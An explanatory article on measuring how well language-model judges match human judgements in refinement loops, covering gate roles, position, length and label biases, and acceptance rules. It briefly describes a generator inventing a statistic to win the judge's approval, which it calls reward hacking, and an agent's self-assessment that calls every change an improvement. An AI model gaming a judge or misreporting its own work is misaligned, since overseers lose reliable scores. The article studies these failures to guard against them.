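# Validating language-model judges against human judgements in iterative refinement loops

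## How a language-model judge works inside a refinement loop

An iterative refinement loop is a program that uses a large language model to improve a piece of work over several rounds. One model, the generator, writes a first version, and a second model call, the judge, gives feedback on it. The generator then revises the work, and the judge helps to decide whether the loop keeps the new version. The judge may be a different model or the same model with a different prompt. Developers use judges because every round needs a verdict and people are slow and expensive. Validating a judge means measuring how closely its verdicts match those that people would give.

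A refinement loop can revise prose, an answer to a question, a computer program, the prompt that steers another model (as in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026)), or the standing instructions of an agent, which is a model that acts through tools. Prompts and instructions are hard to judge by reading, so a loop usually runs them and judges the results. In the baseline that *SAGE* (2026) aims to improve, the loop keeps an edit to an agent's "skill" only if the agent then solves more of the validation questions than it did with the current version.

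### One essay, two rounds

Suppose a user wants an essay arguing that a town should close its high street to cars. The generator writes a complete draft from the assignment. No other version exists yet, so this draft becomes the incumbent, the version the loop currently keeps.

To write the critique, the judge receives the assignment, the incumbent and usually a list of criteria. It returns a few sentences. In this example, they point out that the third paragraph claims shops will earn more but offers no evidence, and that the essay doesn't answer the objection that lorries still have to deliver. The generator then receives the assignment, the incumbent and the critique, and writes a whole new essay, the candidate. The candidate includes a paragraph on early-morning deliveries and a sentence saying that takings rose 18 per cent in a similar town.

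The judge receives the assignment, the criteria, the candidate, and either the incumbent or its stored score. It returns a verdict, say 7 out of 10 against the incumbent's 6. An acceptance rule turns that verdict into an action. The simplest rule is to keep the candidate if it scores higher, so in this case the second essay becomes the incumbent.

In round two, the judge's feedback is that the ending is flat. The generator writes a livelier ending but drops the delivery paragraph. The judge gives this candidate a 6, so the loop discards it and keeps the essay from round one. The loop has reached its limit of two rounds, so it returns that essay and reports that the score rose from 6 to 7.

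The judge did three jobs here: as critic it suggested changes, as gate it accepted one candidate and rejected another, and as final evaluator it rated the result. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) makes much the same distinction between evaluators that identify what went wrong, gates that accept or reject, and a "lockbox" of tests that the loop has never used for selection. Many loops use one model for all three jobs, and some leave a job out.

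Different jobs can also require different inputs. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), the judge acting as gate reads the agent's summary of its change, the full files, a line-by-line comparison with the deployed version and the judge's own past verdicts. Another gate in the same experiment relied only on the agent's own assessment, and it accepted every change because the agent called each one an improvement.

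### Where the loop came from

The loop in roughly this form dates from March 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model with separate prompts for drafting, feedback and rewriting. In its feedback, the model was asked to point to particular phrases and propose a concrete action. Each rewriting prompt included the earlier drafts and comments, and the process ran for at most four rounds. The loop had no gate, so it returned the last version.

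Across seven tasks, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always did better with the loop than without it, but the gains varied widely. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6 per cent, while its accuracy on maths problems rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. The critic was the weakest part of the loop on maths, where ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" in 94 per cent of cases. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in maths and code and traced nearly all of them to the feedback, which put the error in the wrong place in 33 per cent of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61 per cent. Some rounds did not help, because when the model invented acronyms, one quality could improve while another declined. The researchers therefore had the model score several qualities and used the scores as a simple gate to choose among versions.

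*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work among three components: an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that turns the score into written advice for the next attempt. Depending on the task, the evaluator can be a language model, an exact match with a known answer, a hand-written rule, or unit tests that the system wrote itself (small checks that run a program and compare its output with the expected one).

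Shinn and colleagues also tested the loop with the tests and the written reflection removed one at a time. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 alone solved 60 per cent, and with both tests and reflection it solved 68 per cent. With tests but no reflection it solved 60 per cent. With reflection but no tests it solved 52 per cent, which was worse than using no loop at all. Shinn and colleagues attribute this drop to the agent's inability to tell when its program was already correct, which led it to keep making harmful edits.

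### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

A judge can score one text on a scale, compare two texts and pick the better one or declare a tie, or mark each specific requirement in a rubric as met or not met.

A rubric still has to yield a number before a gate can use it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe the usual formula. Each requirement *k* has a weight *w*ₖ, and the score is

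score = (sum of *w*ₖ over the requirements marked true) ÷ (sum of the positive *w*ₖ).

Suppose the essay's rubric gives 5 points for arguing the assigned side, 3 for naming a source for every figure and 2 for answering the delivery objection. An essay that meets only the first and last requirements scores 7/10, or 0.7. A rubric item can also have a negative weight, as a penalty. If the rubric adds an item worth −3 for any invented statistic, and the judge detects one in the same essay, the score drops to 0.4.

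A judge that scores each text separately may miss small differences between two texts. It also often produces ties, and the rule "keep it if it scores higher" can't tell which of two tied texts is better. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had judge models of 7 to 70 billion parameters rate ten answers to the same question, and the judges often gave the top marks to a large share of them. Comparing the answers in pairs generally worked better. The number of pairs grows quickly, with ten answers making 45, but a loop that compares one candidate with one incumbent needs only one pair per round.

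### Sensitivity and specificity

Whatever the format, the gate either accepts or rejects each output. If people also label each output good or bad, the two judgements can combine in four ways. The counts below come from *Edit Recommendation* (2026), in which a language model sorted 150 samples and accepted only those it labelled "clear". Here, samples that people labelled "clear" count as good and all others as bad.

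| | People call it good | People call it bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 93 | 7 |
| **Judge rejects** | 28 | 22 |

Sensitivity, the share of outputs people call good that the judge also accepts, is 93 of 121, or 77 per cent. Specificity, the share of outputs people call bad that the judge also rejects, is 22 of 29, or 76 per cent. When a gate compares a candidate with an incumbent, "good" means people prefer the candidate. Low sensitivity then makes the loop discard real improvements, and low specificity lets it replace a better version with a worse one.

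Both percentages depend on how the sample was put together, so the same judge can look careless or strict. The judge accepted exactly 100 of the samples and rejected exactly 50, which suggests that someone chose them by verdict. If the judge had rejected four in every five samples before that selection, and each row of the table kept its proportions, sensitivity would be 29 per cent and specificity 96 per cent.

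A judge that is too strict and one that is too lenient can have the same overall rate of agreement with humans. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), human researchers and a GPT-5.6 Sol judge decided whether 156 attempts to move software to a new technology were genuine, and they agreed on 140, or 90 per cent. The judge was too strict in 14 of the 16 disagreements. If it had been too lenient in those 14 cases, the agreement rate would have been the same, but the judge would harm a refinement loop in a quite different way. This is a good reason to report sensitivity and specificity alongside any overall correlation, as recommended in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for getting web pages cited by AI search tools.

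### Why passing one test does not cover the other jobs

A language-model judge can do well in one role in a refinement loop and fail in another, because each role requires something different. As a gate, it has to rank two similar versions correctly. As a final evaluator, it has to give accurate absolute scores, because someone will treat a 7 out of 10 as a measure of quality. As a critic, it has to prompt changes that people would welcome.

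In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's scores on a ten-point scale with those of a patent attorney for 22 drafts. The judge ranked the quality of the figures much as the attorney did (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect), but its scores were 2.6 points too high on average. For the strength of the claims, the legal core of a patent, its scores were off by only 0.06 points on average, but the correlation was 0.10, so it could hardly tell a stronger draft from a weaker one. The drafts may have differed little on that criterion, which would also lower the correlation.

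The same judge also criticised drafts in a revision loop. Over four rounds, its overall score for drafts from GPT-5.6 Sol, run at the lowest reasoning setting, rose from 5.43 to 6.71. Drafts that the model revised without seeing the judge's report reached 6.33, so the critique added 0.38 points, as scored by the judge that wrote it. Koike-Akino and colleagues say that this does not establish an improvement by professional standards.

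Zhou and colleagues tested the same judges on choosing between answers and on critiquing them. SFR-Judge 70B, a model trained for judging, was useful for choosing. When it picked from ten answers, it closed about 17 per cent of the gap between the generator's default answer and the best available choice. After up to nine rounds of revision based on its critiques, however, results averaged about 5 per cent below the better of two options that needed less computation, which were to keep the default answer or to let the judge pick from ten fresh ones. None of the judges in the refinement test beat both options. The critiques often focused on style, praising readable answers that contained mistakes and finding fault with correct ones.

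Newer judges have done better as critics. Zhang and colleagues found that one round of judge-guided revision raised scores in all eight of their settings, by between 1.1 and 22.8 points. However, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, did the final scoring, and the judge had used the rubric when choosing what the generator should improve. The gains show that the critiques moved answers towards the rubric, but they don't show whether people would have preferred the new answers.

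An accept-or-reject step that catches more errors may still help less. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested different reviewers with the same generator, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The generator solved 52 of 100 olympiad maths problems on its first attempt. A reviewer then accepted each solution or rejected it with a critique. Each rejected solution was revised once, and the revision became the final answer. The study used known answers instead of human labels.

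| Reviewer | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Wrong answers repaired | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | 34 of 52 | 41 of 48 | 9 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51 of 52 | 27 of 48 | 12 | 64 |

Self-review had much higher specificity, but its six-point gain could be due to chance. The other model produced a twelve-point gain that could not be, although the trial was too small to show that one reviewer was better than the other. In 16 per cent of cases the program could not read gpt-oss-20b's review. Tanveer counted these as acceptances, which raises the model's measured sensitivity and lowers its measured specificity. Self-review rejected 18 correct solutions, but this did less harm than it might have because the generator kept its answer in 15 of those cases. In the other three, it changed to a wrong answer.

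Checking a judge's verdicts does not measure whether the generator acts on its criticism. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) describes a reviewer that was right more often than its rival, but whose useful criticisms changed the next answer far less often. The content of the criticism also matters. In *CriticGEC* (2026), a study of correcting Chinese grammar, full written critiques raised the generator's score on one test set from 19 to 46, on a measure that combines how many errors it fixed with how many of its changes were right. A bare "incorrect, try again" made the generator find slightly more errors but introduce many more bad corrections. *RealCritic* (2025) validates a critic directly by giving its critique to a generator and checking whether the revised answer is better.

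### A fixed sample and a moving loop

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did much to establish the practice of validating a judge by its agreement with people. They collected answers from six models to 80 questions and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85 per cent of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81 per cent. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 per cent. Comparison with human labels is still the standard check, and Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) observe in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* that judges' verdicts rarely get any other scrutiny.

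A judge's measured agreement with people depends on the sample used to test it. GPT-4's agreement ranged from about 70 per cent, when the two models being compared were evenly matched, to nearly 100 per cent, when one was far stronger. Most comparisons in a refinement loop are of the harder, evenly matched kind, because the candidate and incumbent come from the same generator and may differ by only a paragraph.

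The proportion of good outputs also changes during a run. If a judge with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent is checked on 100 outputs, half of them good, it accepts 45 good ones and 10 bad ones, so 82 per cent of what it accepts is good. Late in a run, when the easy improvements are gone, perhaps 10 candidates in 100 are better than the incumbent. With the same error rates, the judge then accepts 9 good candidates and 18 bad ones, so only a third of what it accepts is good.

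The judge's error rates may also change inside a loop. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers that no model had revised in response to its criticism. In a loop, the model writes each candidate in response to the judge's last critique, and a candidate becomes the incumbent only if the judge scores it higher. If the 18 per cent rise in takings was invented, the model added it because the judge's critique called for evidence, the judge then gave that draft a higher score, and every later draft inherited the claim. Enough errors of this kind amount to reward hacking, in which the judge's score rises while the quality people care about stays flat or falls.

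## What the judge is shown and how it is asked

The judge in the essay example could not tell whether the generator had invented the 18 per cent rise in takings. It received only the assignment, the criteria and the drafts, none of which contained sales figures for the other town.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) give a real example of this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. It comes from RAGTruth, a collection of answers from AI assistants that look up passages before replying, in which human annotators marked the errors. One user wanted to know what people typically pay to build an extra storey onto their home. The assistant looked up three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the reply three times, and it found nothing wrong each time. When the judge also received the passages, it flagged the reply, because the first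 passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The same reply would have been correct if the passages had not mentioned cost. A judge that reads only the reply has identical input in both situations, so it has no basis for accepting the reply in one and rejecting it in the other. A more capable model doesn't solve this, because although it may be able to estimate the cost of building work, it can't infer from the reply what the three passages contained.

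### How much the source helps

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges with and without the source document on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark in which people have labelled whether a source document supports each claim. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

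In this test, whether the judge saw the document mattered much more than which model was the judge. Without the document, the choice of judge changed the score by at most 0.022, although the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The worst judge with the document easily beat the best judge without it. Three models are too few to show how far a stronger judge could get on general knowledge.

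The source did not always help this much. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on a set of dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. On translations from English, the share of errors the judge found was 7 to 11 percentage points lower with the source than without it.

The source also has to be the right one. On RAGTruth, a judge made 12.4 false complaints per error-free answer without any passages, 7.5 with the correct passages, and 20.9 with passages from a different question. The judge didn't need the whole source, however. When it received only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11 per cent of the source, it found 91 per cent of the errors, compared with 93 per cent when it received everything.

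The wording of the request made a smaller difference. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. These RAGTruth counts are less certain than the LLM-AggreFact scores because they rely on a small language model to match complaints to marked errors, and nobody checked its output by hand.

### What happens when a generator acts on uninformed feedback

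A judge that lacks the source can also make the work worse, because the generator acts on its criticisms. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as length or format. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses covering 1,664 constraints. Gemini 2.5 Flash then gave feedback, each model revised its own responses once, and a program counted how many constraints the revisions met. The loop had no gate, so every revision replaced the original.

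The responses met 84 per cent of the constraints before revision. The table shows how that share changed.

| Feedback to the generator | Change in pass rate | Constraints broken |
|---|---|---|
| From a judge that saw only the response | −0.145 | 331 |
| None, just an instruction to revise | +0.025 | 56 |
| From a judge that also saw the instruction | +0.038 | 64 |
| A perfect list of the failed constraints | +0.059 | 13 |

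The four kinds of feedback differed much less in how many constraints they fixed. The generator fixed 90 with the uninformed judge's feedback and 98 with no feedback. The harm came from edits that broke constraints the response had already met. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had wrongly complained about the constraint itself. The other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else.

The informed judge's feedback did no harm overall, but the experiment doesn't show that it was useful. Its lead over no feedback was only 0.013, and in a subset of 300 responses it produced a smaller gain than no feedback did (0.048 against 0.059). Asking the judge whether the response met every constraint, instead of whether it was good, reduced its false complaints about satisfied constraints from 55 to 41 per cent but did not improve the revised responses.

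On the same subset, Kumar and colleagues ran the loop for three rounds. With the uninformed judge, the pass rate fell from 0.851 to 0.731 after the first round, then to 0.706 and 0.683. With the informed judge, the pass rate rose in each round, though by only 0.002 in the third. A gate might have stopped some of the decline, but it would not have done so reliably if it used the same uninformed judge.

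The uninformed judge in this test did not see the task at all, whereas most real judges see at least the user's request. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which the judge saw the request with its constraints removed, as if a developer had put them in a separate system prompt. The pass rate still fell by 0.080, and two repeat runs gave almost the same result. A loop can easily create this situation by sending the judge the user's message but not the standing instructions that the generator has to follow.

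The results were weaker on two other benchmarks. On HaluEval QA, a set of factual questions, the judge saw the question but not the supporting facts. Its feedback lowered the share of correct answers by 0.037, but telling the generator to revise without feedback lowered it by 0.030, so the feedback may have done little harm. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the uninformed judge's feedback also lowered the score by 0.037, a drop that could be due to chance. Telling the generator to revise without feedback lowered the score much more, by 0.193.

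Gemini 2.5 Flash was not clearly useful on either benchmark even when it was shown the source or the problem. Its feedback raised the HaluEval score by 0.013, which is within the noise, and lowered the GSM8K score by 0.020. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge and was shown the material, its feedback raised scores on all three benchmarks by 0.057 to 0.157. Without the material, its feedback lowered all three. Missing material was therefore harmful with both judges, but the benefit of supplying it depended on the judge.

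Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho based their predictions on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's theory of how control systems work. They wrote down 83 predictions and tested 81. Only 32 met the thresholds they had set, and most of the theory's numerical predictions failed. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them. The measured effects of showing or hiding the source are much better supported than the theory.

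### When a reference answer helps

Developers often have a reference answer and can give it to the judge instead of the source. Kumar and colleagues compared the two approaches on HaluEval QA and on FRANK, which contains news summaries whose factual errors people have labelled. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's balanced accuracy.

| What the judge received besides the text | FRANK news summaries | HaluEval QA answers |
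|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

On the factual questions, which each had only one right answer, the reference helped the judge more than the source did. Some of this advantage comes from the design of the test, because a correct answer largely repeats the reference and is easy to approve. A fairer comparison is the share of wrong answers the judge caught, which was only slightly higher with the reference (88 per cent) than with the source (85 per cent).

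On the news summaries, the reference, a good human-written summary, did not help by itself and undid most of the benefit of the article. The judge wrongly flagged 31 per cent of the correct sentences when it was shown only the article, and 70 per cent when it was shown the reference as well. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated the reference as a list of everything a summary could say. Two good summaries of an article can pick different facts, so a true sentence may state a fact that the reference leaves out, and the judge then calls the sentence unsupported.

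Each half of the comparison uses only one dataset and one judge, although three runs of each gave nearly the same results. Writing the town-centre essay is more like summarising news than answering a factual question, because many different essays could be good. A judge shown a model essay might reject the paragraph on early-morning deliveries just because the model essay didn't have one.

A judge that is given no reference can apparently supply its own. On HaluEval QA, a judge that saw only the answers wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the correct ones. When it also saw the questions, but no supporting facts, it flagged 54 per cent. Kumar and colleagues think the question prompted the judge to form its own idea of the answer and reject anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the only cause.

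### Order of presentation

A gate that compares a candidate with the incumbent has to put one of them first. If swapping them changes which text the judge prefers, at least one of its two verdicts is wrong, whatever people would think of the texts. This makes it easy to test for order effects without human labels.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how the order of summaries affects judges' choices, using 200 science articles from the Guardian. Four models wrote summaries of about the same length for each article, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order changed their choice in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

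In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge tended to favour the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, tended to prefer the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when the article came after them. Moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom could therefore reverse the bias.

If a loop always shows the old and new versions in the same order, position bias favours the same one in every round. When the article came after the summaries, GPT-5-mini chose whichever summary came second for 40 per cent of pairs, whichever came first for 8 per cent, and the same summary in both orders for the remaining 51 per cent. Suppose a gate has these rates and its consistent verdicts favour the candidate half the time. The candidate then wins about 66 per cent of comparisons if the loop always puts it second, and about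 34 per cent if the loop always puts it first.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out that this preference does not average out over many comparisons in the same order. It also notes earlier evidence that the bias is strongest when two texts are nearly equal in quality, as a candidate and its incumbent often are.

The size of position bias varies greatly between models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50% for 21 judges. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 showed signs of an order effect in 908 comparisons. It chose the second text in both orders in 794 of them, and the first text in both orders in only one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that position bias had almost disappeared from the 2026 models it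 tested.

A newer judge may therefore have little overall preference for one position but still give verdicts that depend on the order. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, when the article came last, GPT-OSS-120b chose whichever summary was shown first in both orders for 11 per cent of pairs, and whichever was shown second for 12 per cent. Its verdict changed with the order in nearly a quarter of pairs, but a measure based on the first summary's share of wins would show almost no bias because the two tendencies nearly cancel out. A developer should count how often the verdict changes with the order, using pairs from the loop itself.

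The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and count a win for the candidate only if it wins both times. In the GPT-5-mini example, the candidate would then win about 26 per cent of comparisons, and about half would have no clear winner. Swapping the order doubles the number of judge calls. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) investigates whether a model's internal activity during the first call can predict that its verdict will change when the order is swapped, which could make some second calls unnecessary.

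Zarei and colleagues found that letting the judge declare a tie, with no other change, raised total disagreement between the two presentation orders in six of eight settings, partly because judges called a tie in one order and named a winner in the other. The tie option worked better when the judge also wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing them on one criterion at a time. Together, the tie option and the written analysis cut disagreement by 44 to 65 per cent compared with criterion-by-criterion judging that used neither.

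Much of the new consistency came from ties. Under the combined method, the same summary won in both orders in only 9 to 29 per cent of comparisons, so a gate would often have no winner to act on. Zarei and colleagues collected no human judgements, so the experiment doesn't show that the more consistent verdicts were closer to what people would choose.

### Length

Swapping the order of the texts doesn't correct a judge's preference for longer ones, because the same text is longer in both orders. This preference is a particular problem in a refinement loop, because critiques often call for more evidence or another objection, and the generator responds by adding sentences.

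Before Zarei and colleagues controlled for length, the longer summary in a pair won 74 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When they required every summary to be about a tenth as long as its article, the longer one won 57 per cent. Some of the original preference may have been reasonable, since a longer summary can include more of the important facts.

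Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, came closer to isolating length. They had a model add or remove a few phrases without changing an answer's meaning, and human raters found the edited answers about as good as the originals. Llama-3.1-8B, scoring single answers out of 10, gave the originals an average of 5.84, the padded versions 6.00 and the shortened ones 5.24. Shortening therefore lowered this judge's average score by 0.60, while padding raised it by only 0.16, so a similar judge used as a gate might reject a candidate whose only change was to remove repetition.

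Length bias has also persisted more than position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found length bias in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested.

The most direct remedy is to hold both versions to the same length. Asking the generator for a word count isn't enough, since first drafts in Zarei and colleagues' experiment came within 10 per cent of the target only 7 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The researchers used a program to count words and send back the difference until the summary fitted. Enforcing a length can remove useful content along with padding, so it suits tasks with a natural length limit better than tasks where a good revision may need more space.

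### Labels that reveal the newer version

A judge may also learn which text is the revision from a filename, a note or a heading such as "improved draft". Xu and colleagues tested this by adding notes to answers without changing the answers. A note that the response had been "carefully revised and professionally refined" raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 5.84 to 6.61. A note calling the response raw AI output that no human had reviewed lowered the average to 5.27. Human raters who compared answers with and without such notes judged them equally good.

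Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was among the more easily swayed of the seven judges. Across five kinds of flattering change, including the note about revision, its scores rose by an average of 0.24 points, while GPT-4.1's rose by 0.02. But unflattering changes lowered GPT-4.1's scores by an average of 0.36 points.

Labels can also change the result of a direct comparison. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) told judges that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the dates. On 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 per cent of the time when it had the newer date and 42 per cent when it had the older one. This shift of 30 percentage points was the largest across two datasets and two judges. The smallest was 4 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories. Version numbers may have less effect, because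 two drafts from the same afternoon are much closer in age than texts from 1950 and 2025.

The judges in this experiment also explained their choices, but they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned the dates. A developer who reads a judge's explanations to check whether labels influence it could easily miss the problem.

Labels still affect newer models' scores, though usually not by much. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon give four documents scores out of 10, 152 times under each of six filenames. The filename typically changed average scores by 0.1 to 0.2 points, but it changed Claude Sonnet 5.5's average for one document by as much as 0.85 points, enough to decide a close comparison between two drafts. A second experiment included filenames ending in "_v2", but its main results concern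 labels that name a person or a model as the author.

Researchers can test whether labels affect a judge's verdicts by swapping only the labels on a real candidate and incumbent and counting how often the verdict changes. This is more useful than giving the judge two copies of the same text with different labels, which is an easy test but proves little if the judge passes. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges that could decline to choose did so in about 98 per cent of cases with identical texts, yet labels still shifted their verdicts when the texts differed.

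A gate doesn't need information about which version is newer, so hiding it is safest. Popov suggests scrambling a document's metadata before a judge sees the document. In a loop, a program can strip out filenames, version numbers and notes about revision, then present the drafts as "Text A" and "Text B" in both orders. The judge should also make the comparison in a fresh conversation, since its earlier critique would reveal which draft responds to it.

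Hiding which version is newer is harder when the judge needs to see what changed. The gate described earlier for an agent's files uses the agent's summary of its edit and a line-by-line comparison with the deployed version, and both reveal which version is the candidate. The comparison can at least be shown in both directions, so that each version appears in turn as the revision. The summary is easier to leave out, because it is the agent's own account of why its change is an improvement.

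## Rules for accepting or rejecting a revision

The essay loop kept any candidate that scored higher than the incumbent. Other acceptance rules are looser or stricter, and the choice of rule determines how much harm a wrong verdict does.

### Accepting everything, and what a gate adds

The loosest rule accepts every revision, as Self-Refine did. This works well if the generator rarely makes an answer worse. Suppose revising 100 answers would correct 20 wrong ones and spoil 5 right ones. Accepting every revision gives a net gain of 15 correct answers. A stricter rule that accepts 10 of the corrections and 1 of the harmful revisions gains only 9, because it blocks 4 harmful revisions but also 10 useful ones.

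*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) gives the general formula for a gate's advantage over accepting every revision. It is the number of harmful changes the gate blocks minus the number of useful changes it blocks, all divided by the number of answers. A gate can therefore improve on the first drafts and still do worse than accepting every revision, so a developer should compare it with both.

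Gates are more valuable when most revisions don't help. Suppose 20 of 100 revisions are real improvements. The table shows what different judges would accept.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Improvements accepted | Other revisions accepted | Share of accepted revisions that are improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, accept everything | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 0.80 and 0.95 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
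| 0.96 and 0.25 | 19 | 60 | 24% |

If 20 of 100 proposed revisions are improvements, and a judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both kinds of revision, it accepts 16 improvements and 16 revisions that are not improvements. If each of those other 16 does as much harm as an improvement does good, the loop makes no net progress. Raising specificity to 0.95 reduces the wrongly accepted revisions to 4, which leaves a net gain of 12. Perfect sensitivity would leave a net gain of only 4, because the judge would accept all 20 improvements but still accept the same 16 others.

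In general, if a share *p* of revisions are improvements and the judge has sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the share of accepted revisions that are improvements is

*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

The last row of the table uses figures close to those of real judges. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of model-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Compared with human labels, most of the judges had a sensitivity above 96 per cent and a specificity below 25 per cent. About 7.5 per cent of the human-labelled feedback was invalid, so a judge with those rates would agree with people about 91 per cent of the time. In a loop where most revisions fail to help, using the same judge would be little better than accepting every revision. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and judging feedback differs from comparing two drafts.

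### Keep if better

The treatment of ties matters in a keep-if-better rule. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) studies loops that edit the software around an agent, in which a model sometimes adds a safeguard against a mistake the agent never made. If the rule is to keep any revision that is not worse, the loop accepts such a safeguard the first time the model proposes it, because a safeguard that does nothing cannot lower the score.

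Requiring a strictly higher score blocks a useless edit on its own, but lets it through if the same revision also contains a useful one. In 2 of 60 runs under the strict rule, a useless safeguard was accepted alongside real fixes and was still there in round four. If the chance of accepting a useless edit is *q* in each round, the chance of accepting at least one in *k* rounds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ, or 64 per cent when *q* is 5 per cent and *k* is 20.

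The essay loop has the same problem. Its first revision added a useful paragraph on deliveries and a possibly invented figure for takings, and the gate could only accept or reject them together. Smaller revisions would let the judge evaluate each change separately.

A higher average can also hide losses. If a prompt edit fixes six test items and breaks five that the old prompt solved, the score rises by one item and the loop keeps the edit. *SAGE* measured this for agents whose answers a program could check. Under the keep-if-better rule, accepted edits broke between 2.5 and 42.8 per cent of the items that the current version solved, depending on the model and benchmark. *SAGE* proposes a rule that compares the two versions item by item, caps the share of solved items that an edit may break, and applies a statistical test to the gain. The rule can also count a broken item more heavily than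 a fixed one.

### Requiring a margin

A margin rule accepts a candidate only if it beats the incumbent by a set amount, so the loop ignores small leads that may be due to noise. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) models acceptance rules mathematically, mainly for loops that score each version on a set of test items. It shows that if the margin τ is greater than ν, the largest likely error in the measured gain, then with high probability every accepted candidate raises the true average by at least τ − ν, and the loop never returns to a version it has replaced.

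The full guarantee can require a margin so large that a loop accepts almost no edits. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations with 100 test items in each of six categories, the margin had to be 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the loops accepted only one edit in 18,000 runs. In practice a developer would use a smaller margin and give up the guarantee.

Smaller margins still helped when Qwen3-4B, a small model, edited a prompt that was already good. Each version of the rule had ten runs of 100 decisions. The margins are in standard errors, which measure how much the gain would vary between samples of test items.

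| Margin | Runs in which the average fell by more than 0.02 | Accepted edits with no gain on separate test items | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 10 | 54 of 120 | 0.037 |
| 1 standard error | 0 of 10 | 9 of 39 | 0.034 |
| 2 standard errors | 0 of 10 | 4 of 12 | 0.013 |

The smaller margin prevented the falls with almost no loss of progress, while the larger one blocked most of the progress, and two of its ten runs accepted no revisions.

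A loop that revises a single essay has no set of test items, and much of the noise comes from the judge. A developer can estimate that noise by having the judge score the same essay several times. Requiring a revision to beat the current version by a margin doesn't correct a consistent bias, however. If the judge gives extra points for length, the generator can meet a larger margin by adding more padding. When the loop picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, that score is also likely to be inflated, and a margin set for a single comparison doesn't allow for this.

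### Comparing the candidate with the incumbent directly

A loop can also ask the judge which of two texts is better, or a narrower question about them, without scoring either. In *HERO* (2026), a method for generating programs, the loop first runs the revised program and rejects it if it fails the available checks. The model that wrote the revision then compares it with the current version, using the results of running the code. The loop accepts the revision only if the model finds that the changes fix a problem seen in those results or follow a convention from retrieved examples. The checks set a minimum standard that doesn't depend on the model's opinion, but the model still judges its own work in the last step.

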